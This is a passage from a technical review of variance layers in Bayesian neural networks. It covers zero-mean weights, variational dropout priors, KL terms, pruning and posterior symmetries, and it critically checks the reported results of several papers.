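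Neklyudov and colleagues found a similar pattern on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They picked four units at random from a variance layer in a convolutional network and plotted the distribution of each unit's activation for each of the ten digits, averaged over the images of that digit. All the distributions were centred on zero but had different widths. Neklyudov and colleagues call these widths "energy levels". Some levels corresponded to a single digit and others to a group of digits.

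A unit can't separate digits to which it gives the same width, so the network has to combine units that group the digits differently, as in a complementary code. The plots match the toy picture well, but they are qualitative and cover four units on an easy data set. They don't show how much of the classification depends on these levels.

### Random signs and uniform weights

The weights do not need to be Gaussian for this mechanism to work. Any distribution symmetric around zero can have a width that depends on the data, and Neklyudov and colleagues tried two besides the Gaussian. In the Bernoulli version, each weight is $+\sigma_{ij}$ or $-\sigma_{ij}$ with equal probability. In the uniform version, each weight is drawn uniformly from the interval $[-\sigma_{ij}, \sigma_{ij}]$. Both versions reached 98.7% accuracy, compared with 99.3% for the Gaussian version.

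In the Bernoulli version, the magnitude of each weight is fixed after training and only its sign is random, so the layer can store information only in the magnitudes. In the two-pixel example, the activation is now always 3 or −3 for class A and 0.3 or −0.3 for class B, so a threshold of 0.65 on its absolute value always separates the classes. The activation's magnitude becomes noisy again when many inputs are active, because the random signs make the terms partly cancel in some draws and add up in others. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many such terms is approximately Gaussian, with the same variance formula as before.

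The three versions should therefore behave similarly in a layer with many active inputs, and they roughly did. The difference is still noticeable, since 98.7% accuracy on MNIST's 10,000 test images means 130 errors instead of 70. The uniform weights' variance of $\sigma^2/3$ shouldn't matter, because training can increase $\sigma$ to compensate.

### Pruning by variance

Pruning removes weights from a trained network to save memory and computation. A common criterion for choosing them is the signal-to-noise ratio, the size of a weight's mean divided by its standard deviation. Blundell and colleagues removed weights with a low ratio from their variational networks.

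In *Variational Dropout Sparsifies Deep Neural Networks*, Molchanov, Ashukha and Vetrov (2017) trained a separate noise ratio $\alpha$, the variance divided by the square of the mean, for every weight. Many of these ratios grew very large, and the corresponding weights could be removed. Removing them reduced the number of parameters by a factor of up to 280 in LeNet networks, which are small convolutional classifiers, and up to 68 in a larger VGG-type network.

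In a variance layer, every weight has a signal-to-noise ratio of zero and an infinite $\alpha$. Pruning by either measure would delete the whole layer and everything it has learned. Weights with the same $\alpha$ can therefore be useless in one network and essential in another.

The formula for the width suggests using the standard deviation instead. A weight adds $a_i^2\sigma_{ij}^2$ to the variance of the activation, so for the same input, a weight with a tenth of the standard deviation adds a hundredth of the variance. Suppose a unit has one weight with standard deviation 3 and fifty with standard deviation 0.1, and all its inputs are 1. The variance is $9 + 50 \times 0.01 = 9.5$, and the width is 3.08. Deleting the fifty small weights reduces the width to 3. In an ordinary layer, fifty weights of 0.1 with the same sign would add up to 5 and outweigh a weight of 3.

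Neklyudov and colleagues tested this on a variance layer in LeNet-5, which has two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones. They set every standard deviation below a threshold to zero, raised the threshold step by step, and measured the accuracy of predictions averaged over 20 draws. They could remove up to 98% of the layer's weights with almost no loss of accuracy.

This confirms that the large variances matter and most of the small ones don't. It doesn't show that variance layers are especially easy to compress, because the networks that Molchanov and colleagues pruned 280-fold were also of the LeNet type, and such networks have far more weights than they need. The 98% figure applies only to a single layer and to averaged predictions. Averaging over 20 draws could hide some of the damage to individual draws, since each deleted weight removes an independent source of noise,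 leaving the activations less Gaussian and more dependent on a few random values.

### ReLU turns a width into a mean

So far, the later layers have had to work out the size of an activation. ReLU does much of this for them by replacing negative activations with zero, which makes its average output depend on the width of the activation's distribution.

*Linearly Constrained Weights* (2024), a paper on faster training, gives the two facts needed to calculate this average. A Gaussian with mean zero and width $s$ is positive half the time, and the mean of its positive half is $s\sqrt{2/\pi}$. The mean after ReLU is therefore

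$$\mathbb{E}[\max(0, b)] = \tfrac12\, s \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.40\, s.$$

For the two classes in the example, this gives a mean of 1.20 for class A and 0.12 for class B.

A single ReLU unit classifies poorly because half of the draws are negative and give zero for both classes. Its error rate averages about 30%, compared with 10% when the activation before the ReLU is available. But an ordinary weighted sum over many units works well. The average output of 25 units is 1.20 ± 0.35 for class A and 0.12 ± 0.04 for class B, so the next layer can separate the classes with one threshold, without computing squares or absolute values.

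This affects how we interpret the classifiers but not the basic finding. The variance layer's weights still have zero means, and replacing them with their means still erases the information. But after the ReLU, the signals have means that differ between classes, as in any other network. The success of a ReLU network is therefore not evidence that later layers can use signals whose mean is always zero.

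### The tanh experiment

Neklyudov and colleagues addressed this with networks whose only non-linearity was tanh. Since tanh is an odd function, meaning that $\tanh(-b) = -\tanh(b)$, it maps a distribution centred symmetrically on zero to another one centred on zero. They also removed all biases, because adding a constant before the tanh would destroy this symmetry. They trained LeNet-5 on MNIST in four versions, with ordinary layers everywhere except where the table names a variance layer:

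| Variance layers | Accuracy, single draw | Accuracy, averaged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| Second convolutional layer | 98.8% | 99.4% |
| First fully connected layer | 98.8% | 99.2% |
| Both of these | 93.2% | 97.5% |

Neklyudov and colleagues highlight the case where the first fully connected layer is a variance layer. The only layer after it computes the ten logits as weighted sums, so they conclude that a linear model can reliably distinguish encodings with zero mean.

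But a network built as described can't reach 98.8% with single draws. For any image and any draw of the noise in the first fully connected layer, reversing the sign of all the noise reverses the sign of every activation $b_j$. Because tanh is odd, its outputs change sign too. The output layer has no biases, so each logit is a weighted sum of these outputs and also changes sign. The class that had the largest logit now has the smallest.

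A draw and its negation are equally likely because the Gaussian is symmetric around zero. Negating the draw negates the logits, so at most one of the two can classify an image correctly. Single-draw accuracy therefore can't exceed 50% for any image, whatever the variances are, yet the reported figure is almost twice that. The same argument rules out the 93.2% for the network with two variance layers, because negating the noise in the second of them is enough to negate the logits.

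Adding more layers wouldn't help if they also used tanh and had no biases. *Generalized Transferable Neural Networks for Steady-State Partial Differential Equations* (2026) proves a closely related result for networks with random hidden weights. If the weights are symmetric around zero and the non-linearity is tanh, the activations in all later hidden layers have mean zero. The proof relies on the same reversal of signs.

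The limit doesn't apply to averaged predictions. Suppose that for some image the correct class has a logit of 5 and the other nine have logits of 0. The softmax gives the correct class a probability of 0.94. With reversed noise, its logit is −5 and its probability is 0.001, while each wrong class gets 0.11. Averaging the two draws gives 0.47 for the correct class and about 0.06 for each of the others, so the averaged prediction is right although one of the draws was wrong. The symmetry therefore does not exclude an averaged accuracy of 99.2%, and a network of this type could recognize digits by giving the correct class the logit with the largest spread. This would fail with only two classes, because the average would always be one half for each.

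Some part of the network must therefore have broken the symmetry. Biases in the output layer alone wouldn't be enough. A draw and its reversal can both be right only if the correct class has the largest bias, and only one of the ten digits can have it. Even if that digit were the most common one, at about 11% of the test set, single-draw accuracy would stay below 57%.

Adding a constant between the variance layer and the tanh would be enough to turn a unit's width into a mean, as happens with ReLU. With a constant of 1, the average output after the tanh is 0.73 for a unit of width 0.3 and 0.25 for a unit of width 3. Batch normalization usually includes a trainable constant of this kind, so it could have had this effect if the networks used it.

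The result for the second convolutional layer is easier to explain. Neklyudov and colleagues based their MNIST networks on the version of LeNet-5 in the software library Caffe, which follows each convolutional layer with max pooling. Max pooling keeps only the largest of several neighbouring activations. The largest of several zero-mean numbers tends to be positive, and it tends to be larger when the numbers have a greater spread. Max pooling is not an odd function, so a network that includes it can reach 98.8% with single draws even without biases. But max pooling also turns spread into a mean, so this result doesn't answer the ReLU objection either.

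Neklyudov and colleagues published PyTorch code that, according to its README, reproduces the MNIST results. The README doesn't list the networks' layers, and the paper mentions nothing between the variance layer and the output that would break the symmetry. Until someone explains the single-draw accuracies of 98.8% and 93.2%, the tanh experiment can't support the claim that a linear layer can read zero-mean signals from a single draw.

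## Why training can drive weight means to zero

The variance layers in the previous section had their weight means fixed at zero from the start. In the CIFAR-10 classifier of Neklyudov and colleagues, the means shrank to almost zero during training. The KL term of the ELBO caused this because the network used Gaussian dropout.

### Dropout noise as a weight posterior

Where ordinary dropout multiplies each input of a layer by zero or one, Gaussian dropout multiplies it by a random number with mean 1 and variance $\alpha$. Dropping inputs with probability $p$ corresponds to $\alpha = p/(1-p)$, so a drop rate of 0.5 gives $\alpha = 1$ and a rate of 0.95 gives $\alpha = 19$. Kingma and colleagues moved this noise from the inputs to the weights. With separate standard normal noise $\varepsilon$ for each weight,

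$$w = \mu\,(1 + \sqrt{\alpha}\,\varepsilon) \sim N(\mu,\; \alpha\mu^2).$$

The standard deviation of this Gaussian posterior, $\sqrt{\alpha}\,|\mu|$, is proportional to the magnitude of the mean. At $\alpha = 0.01$, a weight varies by about 10% around its mean. At $\alpha = 10{,}000$, the standard deviation is 100 times the magnitude of the mean, so setting the mean to zero would hardly change a typical draw.

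Kingma and colleagues considered only $\alpha \le 1$ because training became erratic at larger values. The slope of $w$ with respect to $\mu$ is $1 + \sqrt{\alpha}\,\varepsilon$, which at $\alpha = 100$ has a standard deviation of 10 across draws. Molchanov and colleagues removed this noise by training $\mu$ and $\sigma$ separately and computing $\alpha = \sigma^2/\mu^2$ from them. The slope with respect to $\mu$ is then always 1. Their method is sparse variational dropout, the pruning method from the previous section. After training, they delete the weights with $\ln \alpha$ above 3, which corresponds to a drop rate above 0.95.

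### The KL term under three priors

If $\alpha$ is fixed, Gaussian dropout training maximizes the expected log-likelihood and nothing else. For this to be the same as maximizing an ELBO, the KL term must not depend on the means. Kingma and colleagues showed that only one prior has this property, the log-uniform prior $p(w) \propto 1/|w|$. It gives equal weight to every factor of ten, so magnitudes between 0.01 and 0.1 count as much as magnitudes between 1 and 10. The KL term is then

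$$\mathrm{KL} = -\tfrac12 \ln \alpha + \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\left[\ln\left|1 + \sqrt{\alpha}\,\varepsilon\right|\right] + \text{constant}.$$

For large $\alpha$, the expectation grows like $\tfrac12 \ln \alpha$ and cancels the first term, so the KL term levels off. The constant is arbitrary because the integral of $1/|w|$ over all values of $w$ is infinite. Molchanov and colleagues choose it so that the KL term approaches zero as $\alpha$ goes to infinity.

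The Student's t-distribution is bell-shaped with heavy tails, and its degrees of freedom, $\nu$, set how heavy they are. The distribution approaches the log-uniform prior as $\nu$ goes to zero, but it is proper for any positive $\nu$, meaning that its total probability is 1. Neklyudov and colleagues used $\nu = 10^{-16}$, which gives practically the same KL term as the log-uniform prior.

The third option is a Gaussian prior $N(0, \lambda^2)$ with a separate variance for every weight, fitted to the data along with everything else. This is automatic relevance determination (ARD). The KL divergence between the two Gaussians is

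$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac12\left(\ln\frac{\lambda^2}{\sigma^2} + \frac{\mu^2 + \sigma^2}{\lambda^2} - 1\right).$$

The log-likelihood does not depend on $\lambda^2$, so the best value is the one that minimizes this expression. Its slope with respect to $\lambda^2$ is zero at $\lambda^2 = \mu^2 + \sigma^2$. Substituting this value, the last two terms cancel and leave

$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac12 \ln\frac{\mu^2 + \sigma^2}{\sigma^2} = \tfrac12 \ln\left(1 + \frac{1}{\alpha}\right).$$

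A weight with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.1 has $1/\alpha = 64$ and a KL term of 2.09, slightly below the 2.13 it would have under a standard normal prior.

Neklyudov and colleagues print the ARD term as $\ln(1 + 1/\alpha)$, without the factor of $1/2$ that appears in *Variational Dropout via Empirical Bayes* (Kharitonov, Molchanov and Vetrov, 2018) and *Variational Bayesian Dropout with a Hierarchical Prior* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2018). If their code also omitted it, the penalty was twice as strong as the ELBO prescribes, though its minimum would be in the same place.

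The penalty per weight, in nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), falls steadily as $\alpha$ grows:

| $\alpha$ | Log-uniform prior | Fitted Gaussian prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.93 | 2.31 |
| 0.1 | 1.72 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

All three priors are symmetric around zero, and none penalizes a weight for its scale. The log-uniform prior (and in practice the Student prior) has no preferred scale, and the fitted prior adjusts to the weight's own. The penalty therefore depends only on how far the weight's mean is from zero relative to its standard deviation, so a zero-mean weight has no penalty, whatever its variance. Under a standard normal prior, by contrast, the zero-mean weights with standard deviations 3 and 0.3 from the two-pixel example would have penalties of 2.90 and 0.75 nats.

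$\alpha$ can keep growing in two ways, even though noise usually harms predictions and the data term should therefore limit it. In the first, the mean and standard deviation both go to zero, the mean faster, and the weight disappears. Molchanov and colleagues show this for linear regression. With a single input and fixed $\alpha$, the best mean is the least-squares value divided by $1 + \alpha$. At $\alpha = 100$ the mean is about 1% of the least-squares value and the standard deviation about 10% of it, and both go to zero as $\alpha$ grows. Noise can only add to the error in a linear model, so keeping it has no benefit. The second way is possible in networks whose later layers can respond to the size of an activation. The mean goes to zero while the standard deviation settles at a nonzero value, which produces a variance layer.

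### From means to variances during training

Neklyudov and colleagues tracked this process in a VGG-type network on CIFAR-10, with one shared $\alpha$ for each Gaussian dropout layer. At several points in training, they measured accuracy using the mean weights, single draws, averaged predictions, and draws with the means removed. Early on, $\alpha$ was small and the mean weights were enough for accurate predictions. Between epochs 40 and 60 of 100, the information moved from the means to the variances. By the end, the mean weights gave chance accuracy, and removing the means from the draws no longer affected accuracy. In the convolutional layers, $\ln \alpha$ exceeded 15, so the standard deviations were more than 1,800 times as large as the means.

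All three priors led to the same outcome. It took longer with the Student prior, in a run of 500 epochs, because that prior's KL term has no convenient formula. Neklyudov and colleagues estimated the term from one random draw per step, which makes the gradient for $\ln \alpha$ very noisy when $\alpha$ is large. The three KL terms are nearly the same function, which makes the matching outcomes less surprising, and the comparison covers only one architecture on one data set.

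The transition didn't happen in every layer of LeNet-5 on MNIST. All four layers had Gaussian dropout, but only the first fully connected layer became a variance layer. One possible reason is the size of the KL gradient. With the fitted prior, the penalty falls at a rate of $\frac{1}{2(1+\alpha)}$ per weight as $\ln \alpha$ increases, and when a layer shares one $\alpha$, these gradients add up over all its weights. In the Caffe version of LeNet-5, the first fully connected layer has 400,000 weights, and the other three have 500, 25,000 and 5,000. At $\alpha = 1$, the KL gradient pushing $\ln \alpha$ up is therefore 100,000 for the large layer, compared with 125, 6,250 and 1,250 for the others. The data term opposes this increase, but its opposition is weakest in a layer with many redundant weights, where noise does little harm to the fit.

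### Why flexible posteriors reach a worse ELBO

Sharing one $\alpha$ across a layer is a severe restriction. One would expect the ELBO to improve with a separate $\alpha$ for each unit, and to improve further with one for each weight. Neklyudov and colleagues found the opposite on MNIST, using the objective of sparse variational dropout:

| Posterior | Data term | KL term | ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|
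| Means fixed at zero | −4.0 | 0.0 | −4.0 |
| One $\alpha$ per layer | −15.8 | 1.7 | −17.4 |
| One $\alpha$ per unit | −17.0 | 14.4 | −31.4 |
| One $\alpha$ per weight | −33.8 | 568.8 | −602.6 |
| Separate $\mu$ and $\sigma$ per weight (additive) | −31.2 | 196.7 | −227.9 |

On CIFAR-10 the order was the same, with −116.2 for one $\alpha$ per layer, −233.4 per unit and −1453.7 per weight.

In principle, the best ELBO with separate values of $\alpha$ is at least as high as the best with a shared one, because a posterior with a shared $\alpha$ is also a posterior with separate, equal values. The last two rows describe the same set of distributions in different coordinates (apart from means of exactly zero), yet they end 375 nats apart, so the gap must come from the optimization. Neklyudov and colleagues attribute it to poor local optima, in which some weights get stuck at low $\alpha$.

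Only about 200 weights stuck at $\alpha = 0.01$ would account for the entire 568.8 nats, since each adds 2.9 nats to the KL divergence from the log-uniform prior. There is little pressure on any of them to change, because dropping its mean would reduce the KL term by at most 2.9 nats, and the later layers still rely on that mean. When all the weights in a layer share one $\alpha$, they can't have different values of it. As the shared $\alpha$ rises, every weight in the layer gets noisier at the same time, and the rest of the network has to adapt to using the magnitudes of the layer's outputs.

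The better ELBO did not improve predictions. With predictions averaged over weight draws, all five networks had a test accuracy between 99.2% and 99.4%. The two flexible networks also remained usable with mean weights. The stuck weights are the ones that sparse variational dropout keeps.

Training with a separate $\alpha$ per weight can also remove weights too early. Molchanov and colleagues found that, when training started from random weights, the KL term removed many of them before they had learned anything. To avoid this, they either started from a fully trained network or gradually raised the KL term's multiplier from 0 to 1.

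### What happens when the means are removed

At any finite $\alpha$ the means are small but not zero. Neklyudov and colleagues therefore proved a bound on the effect of dropping them. If $D$ weights have the posterior $N(\mu_i, \alpha\mu_i^2)$, replacing it with $N(0, \alpha\mu_i^2)$ changes the averaged probability of any class, for any input, by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{D}{2\pi\alpha}}.$$

The proof divides each weight by its standard deviation. Setting the means to zero then shifts the weight distribution by $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$ in each of $D$ directions, and a rotation turns these shifts into a single shift of length $\sqrt{D/\alpha}$. Because a probability lies between 0 and 1, its average under Gaussian noise changes by at most a constant times the length of the shift.

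The bound goes to zero as $\alpha$ grows, but it is small only when $\alpha$ is large compared with the number of weights. For LeNet's first fully connected layer, Neklyudov and colleagues report $\ln \alpha = 6.9$, or $\alpha \approx 990$. The layer has 400,000 weights, so the bound is 8.0, which is uninformative because no probability can change by more than 1. For the bound to guarantee a change of at most 0.01, $\ln \alpha$ would have to be about 20.3. The bound is tighter for a fully connected layer in the VGG network with 512 inputs and 512 units, where it is 0.51 at the reported minimum of $\ln \alpha = 12$.

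A sharper proof wouldn't help with the LeNet case. Each weight's mean is only 1/31 of its standard deviation, too small to notice in a single weight, but across the layer's 400,000 weights these shifts add up to 20 standard deviations. Anyone who knew the means could therefore tell a draw of the whole layer from a zero-mean draw almost every time. Only measurements can show that the network's output isn't sensitive to this difference. The trained layer's means alone gave 11.3% accuracy, no better than always answering with the most common digit, while a network trained with means fixed at zero reached 99.4% when its predictions were averaged. On CIFAR-10, Neklyudov and colleagues removed the means directly.

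The two LeNet figures are also inconsistent. For large $\alpha$ the KL term is about $D/(2\alpha)$, which gives 200 nats for this layer at $\ln \alpha = 6.9$, but the layer-wise row in the ELBO table lists only 1.7. Either the figures come from different runs or the logarithms have different bases. If the 1.7 is right, $\ln \alpha$ would be about 11.7 and the bound 0.74, which is still too weak to be useful.

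### The objection to the log-uniform prior

The argument so far treats the KL term as part of a Bayesian calculation. *Variational Gaussian Dropout is not Bayesian* (Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2017) disputes this for the log-uniform prior, and *Variational Bayesian dropout* (Hron et al., 2018) extends its critique.

An improper prior, one with infinite total probability, can still give a valid posterior if the data make the total finite, but here they don't. If the likelihood is positive at $w = 0$ and continuous around it, as in ordinary networks, which still give every class some probability when one weight is zero, then it stays above some positive level $r$ close to zero. The prior gives the same mass, $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$, to magnitudes from 0.01 to 0.1, from 0.001 to 0.01, and so on without end. Each range close enough to zero adds at least $2.3\,r$ to the posterior's total, so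 the total is infinite and no rescaling turns it into a probability distribution. The variational posterior therefore has no exact posterior to approximate.

Cutting off the prior at a smallest and a largest magnitude makes it proper, but the posterior then depends on where the cuts are. Hron and colleagues work this out for a logistic regression with one weight and one observation, whose input and label are both 1. If $\ln|w|$ ranges from −5 to 5, their formula gives a posterior mean of about 15. If it ranges from −10 to 10, the mean is about 1,100. Nothing in the problem favours one range over the other.

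Training still works because the ELBO does not include the infinite quantity. Hron and colleagues derived an exact expression for the KL term and proved that it always increases with $\mu^2/\sigma^2$, so it is smallest when the mean is zero. They conclude that the method is penalized maximum likelihood, which maximizes the fit to the data minus a penalty, here on means that are large relative to their noise. The method may predict well, but its uncertainty estimates lack their usual interpretation. The strength of the penalty also becomes a free choice. Kharitonov and colleagues, for example, multiplied the penalty by 0.05 on CIFAR-10 to avoid underfitting.

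Because the log-uniform prior is improper, the ELBO table in Neklyudov and colleagues' paper only ranks the variational posteriors by how well they fit the data, minus a penalty. The paper treats a higher ELBO as meaning that the variational posterior is closer to the exact one, which would be correct with a proper prior.

### Two replies with proper priors

Neklyudov and colleagues responded to the 2017 paper by using the Student prior. This prior is proper, so the posterior is too, and training with it again produces variance layers.

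The reply is formally correct, but the prior is implausible. With $\nu = 10^{-16}$, the chance that a weight is smaller than $10^{100}$ in magnitude is about one in 40 trillion. The prior is proper only because it spreads its probability over such enormous weights. In the one-weight logistic regression, nearly all of the exact posterior also lies beyond $10^{100}$, so no Gaussian fitted to weights of ordinary size approximates it. The omitted constant also matters, because including it makes the KL divergence about 35 nats for each zero-mean weight, or 14 million nats for the 400,000-weight layer. Hron and colleagues had already warned in 2018 that proper priors close to the log-uniform one inherit its pathologies.

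The fitted Gaussian prior is a better answer because the prior and the exact posterior are proper distributions for every value of its variances, which is why Kharitonov and colleagues proposed it. They compared it with sparse variational dropout, again with a separate $\alpha$ for each weight. On MNIST, the fitted prior gave 0.76% error at a compression factor of 132, and sparse variational dropout gave 0.81% at 136. On CIFAR-10, the fitted prior gave 7.75% at 34, and sparse variational dropout gave 8.08% at 38. The two methods are practically interchangeable, as their similar KL terms suggest. These networks made their predictions with mean weights, so the results apply to sparse networks, not variance layers.

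### What the fitted prior contains

In a variance layer, the mean $\mu$ is zero, so the best variance for the fitted prior, $\mu^2 + \sigma^2$, reduces to $\sigma^2$. The prior then equals the variational posterior for every weight, and the KL divergence is zero. This happens because the prior has moved to the posterior, whereas a KL divergence of zero normally means that the posterior has collapsed to the prior and ignores the data.

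In the two-pixel example, the weights with standard deviations 3 and 0.3 would have the priors $N(0, 9)$ and $N(0, 0.09)$, which already separate the classes. Likewise, drawing the MNIST layer's weights from its fitted prior gives a working digit classifier, because that prior was chosen from the data and contains everything the layer has learned.

The variational posterior is a very accurate approximation to the exact one. The probability of the training labels can't exceed 1, so the log evidence can't exceed 0. The ELBO with zero means was −4.0, and it is the same under the fitted prior because the KL term is zero there too. The gap between the log evidence and the ELBO is the divergence from the variational posterior to the exact one, so that divergence is at most 4 nats for the entire layer, given the trained weights of the other layers. But the two posteriors are this close only because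 the fitted prior already predicted the training labels well.

Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, prove a general version. If the likelihood is the same for every weight setting that the prior allows, the posterior equals the prior. If training can choose any prior, and the variational posterior is flexible enough, the ELBO is highest when the two are equal and put all their probability on weights that maximize the likelihood. A prior made of independent zero-mean Gaussians can't concentrate on the best single setting, and only this restriction limits the fit. The KL term doesn't penalize any choice of variances, so training them is maximum likelihood with noisy weights. The fitted prior fixes the mathematical problems that Hron and colleagues criticized, but training variance layers is still maximum likelihood, as they concluded,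 now without a penalty.

Empirical Bayes, which chooses the prior from the data, is a respectable technique when there are few numbers to choose. Here it chooses one for every weight, or 400,000 numbers for 60,000 training images. Molchanov and colleagues warned in 2017 that empirical Bayes can overfit, and listed the fixed prior of sparse variational dropout as an advantage. They also used their method to train networks on images with random labels, which a network can learn only by memorizing. Training removed every weight, and the networks gave the same prediction for every image. When training started from a network that had already memorized the labels, the network could keep them, but its ELBO was lower than the empty network's. The ELBO would not penalize a variance layer for memorizing labels if its variances could store them. Neklyudov and colleagues don't report a test with random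 labels. With the true labels, their variance networks did about as well on test images as ordinary networks, so there was no visible overfitting.

One could penalize the choice of prior variances by giving them a prior of their own. Liu and colleagues put a uniform distribution over a wide interval $[a, b]$ on each prior variance, because a constant prior variance could not be updated from the data. They then represent the variance by a single best value and take the KL term to be $\ln(b - a)$, which doesn't depend on that value, so every variance in the interval gets the same penalty. The KL divergence from a single point to a continuous distribution is actually infinite, which is the second problem that Hron and colleagues identified in Bayesian accounts of dropout. Liu and colleagues' $\ln(b - a)$ is what remains after dropping an infinite constant.

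Kharitonov and colleagues placed a Gamma distribution on the inverse of the prior variance, which does penalize small variances. With a shape parameter of 0.505, halving the standard deviation of a zero-mean weight adds about 0.7 nats to the training loss, provided the weight isn't already tiny. They used this prior to compress networks, and on CIFAR-10, increasing the shape parameter from 0.505 to 0.520 raised the compression factor from 52 to 136 and the error from 7.5% to 7.9%. The prior remains untested on variance layers.

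Models with a learned prior can still predict well. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues show that deep ensembles can also be described as having a learned prior, with the prior and posterior both consisting of the separately trained networks, and ensembles usually predict better than Bayesian networks with fixed priors. *Last Layer Empirical Bayes* (Villecroze, Wang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2025) learned a flexible prior for the last layer's weights by maximizing the expected log-likelihood. On CIFAR-10 this gave 92.85% accuracy, against 92.82% for an ordinary network and 94.82% for an ensemble of five. Over four data sets it did about as well as other methods that use similar amounts of computation, but not consistently better.

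Newer variants of variational dropout also use priors that depend on the data. *Neural Variational Dropout Processes* (2025) treats the improper log-uniform prior as a known limitation and computes the prior from all of a task's data and the posterior from only part of it. *BARNN* (2025), a method for sequence models, uses the average of the posteriors over the data as its prior. It keeps the KL term independent of the weight means, the requirement that led Kingma and colleagues to the log-uniform prior.

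## Zero means that come from symmetry or from ignoring the data

In the variance layers described so far, the weight means are zero because they were fixed at zero or training drove them there, and the variances hold what the layer has learned. The exact posterior of many networks also has zero weight means because of a symmetry, however much the network has learned. A mean-field fit has zero means too when it has stayed at the prior and learned nothing.

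### Two weights and a sign flip

If the network $f(x) = w_2 \tanh(w_1 x)$ has standard normal priors on its two weights, both exact posterior means are zero for any data set. Because tanh is odd, changing the sign of both weights leaves the output the same. The priors don't favour either sign, so the exact posterior gives $(w_1, w_2)$ and $(-w_1, -w_2)$ the same density.

Suppose the data leave only two possibilities for $(w_1, w_2)$, (1.5, 1.5) and (−1.5, −1.5), each with probability one half. Each weight then has mean zero, but the two always have the same sign, so the output $w_2 \tanh(w_1 x)$ at $x = 1$ is always 1.36. If we instead draw each weight independently from 1.5 and −1.5, half of the draws have opposite signs and give −1.36, so the average prediction is zero. The average is zero for any independent weights with zero means, because it equals $\mathbb{E}[w_2]\,\mathbb{E}[\tanh(w_1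 x)] = 0$.

Mean-field training usually avoids this by settling on one of the two copies, for example with a narrow Gaussian around (1.5, 1.5). The fitted means are 1.5 and the exact posterior means are zero, but the predictions are the same because both copies represent the same function. Leaving out the other half of the posterior lowers the ELBO by only $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats.

In wider networks, learning changes the distribution of any single weight very little. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues, 2026) works this out for a linear network with $M$ hidden units, $f(x) = \sum_m w_{1,m} w_{2,m}\, x$, whose only effective parameter is the slope $\beta$. If the data fix the slope, every weight still has mean zero and a variance close to the prior's, and the two weights of a unit have a covariance of $\beta/M$.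 With 100 units, a slope of 1 and a prior variance of 1, the correlation within each pair is about 0.01, which is too small to notice in a plot, but the 100 products add up to a slope of 1. Independent weights with the same individual distributions would give a slope with mean 0 and standard deviation 10.

ReLU networks lack sign-flip symmetry, but their redundancy has a similar effect. Kobialka and colleagues argue that in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the means shrink like $1/\sqrt{M}$ near the best-fitting weights. They also drew up to 10 million samples from the posteriors of small networks on tabular data. Most weights had means near zero, and the weights in the intermediate layers had distributions close to the prior. The covariance matrix nevertheless had clear structure, and the networks showed no sign of ignoring the data.

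Swapping two hidden units, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, also leaves the function unchanged. Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2023), in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, show that the exact posterior is therefore an equally weighted mixture over all orderings of the units. As a result, weights that differ only in which hidden unit they belong to have the same marginal distribution.

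Mixing over orderings of the hidden units hides the differences in variance between units that a variance layer stores. Suppose unit 1 has weight standard deviations of 3 and 0.3 for two pixels, and unit 2 has 0.3 and 3. Mixing the two orderings evenly gives all four weights the same variance, about 4.5. A trained variance layer can have different variances for different units only because it represents one ordering.

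### Learning in the variances and covariances of exact posteriors

In the two-weight example, the information is in the average of the product of the two weights. Such averages are called second moments, and for zero-mean weights they are the variances and covariances. According to recent theory, much of the learning in wide Bayesian networks is in these second moments.

Corti, Pacelli and colleagues (2025), in *Microscopic and collective signatures of feature learning in neural networks*, studied a network with one hidden layer and a squared-error loss. If the width goes to infinity while the data set stays fixed, the hidden weights keep the second moments they have under the prior. If the width and the number of examples grow together, the second moments gain a correction that depends on the inputs and labels and grows almost linearly with the number of examples per hidden unit. Corti and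 colleagues calculated this correction for 1,500 CIFAR-10 images and an odd activation function. At two examples per hidden unit, its entries were no longer negligible next to the prior variance of 1.

The correction includes covariances between weights of the same unit, which a mean-field posterior sets to zero. With these covariances, switching on another input can reduce the variance of a unit's activation, which can't happen in a variance layer. For example, if a unit's two weights each have a variance of 1 and their covariance is −0.9, its activation has a variance of 1 when one input is 1 and the other is 0, and 0.2 when both are 1.

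*Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (Baglioni, Keup and colleagues, 2026) proposes an approximation for deeper networks in which learning only rescales the network's kernel, using at most one number per hidden layer. The kernel is a table of how similar the network's activations are for each pair of inputs, and is again a second moment. The theory closely predicted the test errors of sampled networks with 200 units per layer on MNIST ($R^2 = 0.999$), but it deviated when both the depth and the data set were large.

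Second moments don't capture everything, though. *Mitigating the Curse of Detail* (Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel, 2025) distinguishes networks whose activations keep a zero mean and change only their covariance from networks whose units specialize, meaning that a unit's activation settles around a non-zero multiple of one feature. Its heuristic calculation predicts which pattern appears for a given architecture, width and amount of data. In a tanh network, every specialized state has a mirror image with the signs reversed, so the exact weight means are still zero, as in the two-weight example.

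### One Gaussian for many equivalent copies

A layer with $N$ hidden units has $N!$ equivalent orderings, which for 32 units is about $2.6 \times 10^{35}$. *On Symmetries in Variational Bayesian Neural Nets* (Kurle, Januschowski and colleagues) compares a single Gaussian with an even mixture of all its reordered copies. The two make identical predictions, but the mixture's ELBO is higher by up to the logarithm of the number of copies. For the paper's test network, which had five hidden layers of 32 units and only 128 training points, the difference could reach 408 nats.

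The difference does harm because it varies. It falls to zero when all the copies coincide, which happens if every unit in a layer has the same weight distribution, as under the prior. Training a single Gaussian therefore favours fits in which the units look alike, even when other fits describe the data better. The test network underfitted severely, but it fitted well once Kurle and colleagues stopped the units from being interchangeable by adding fixed skip connections, which carry each layer's input past the layer through a fixed matrix.

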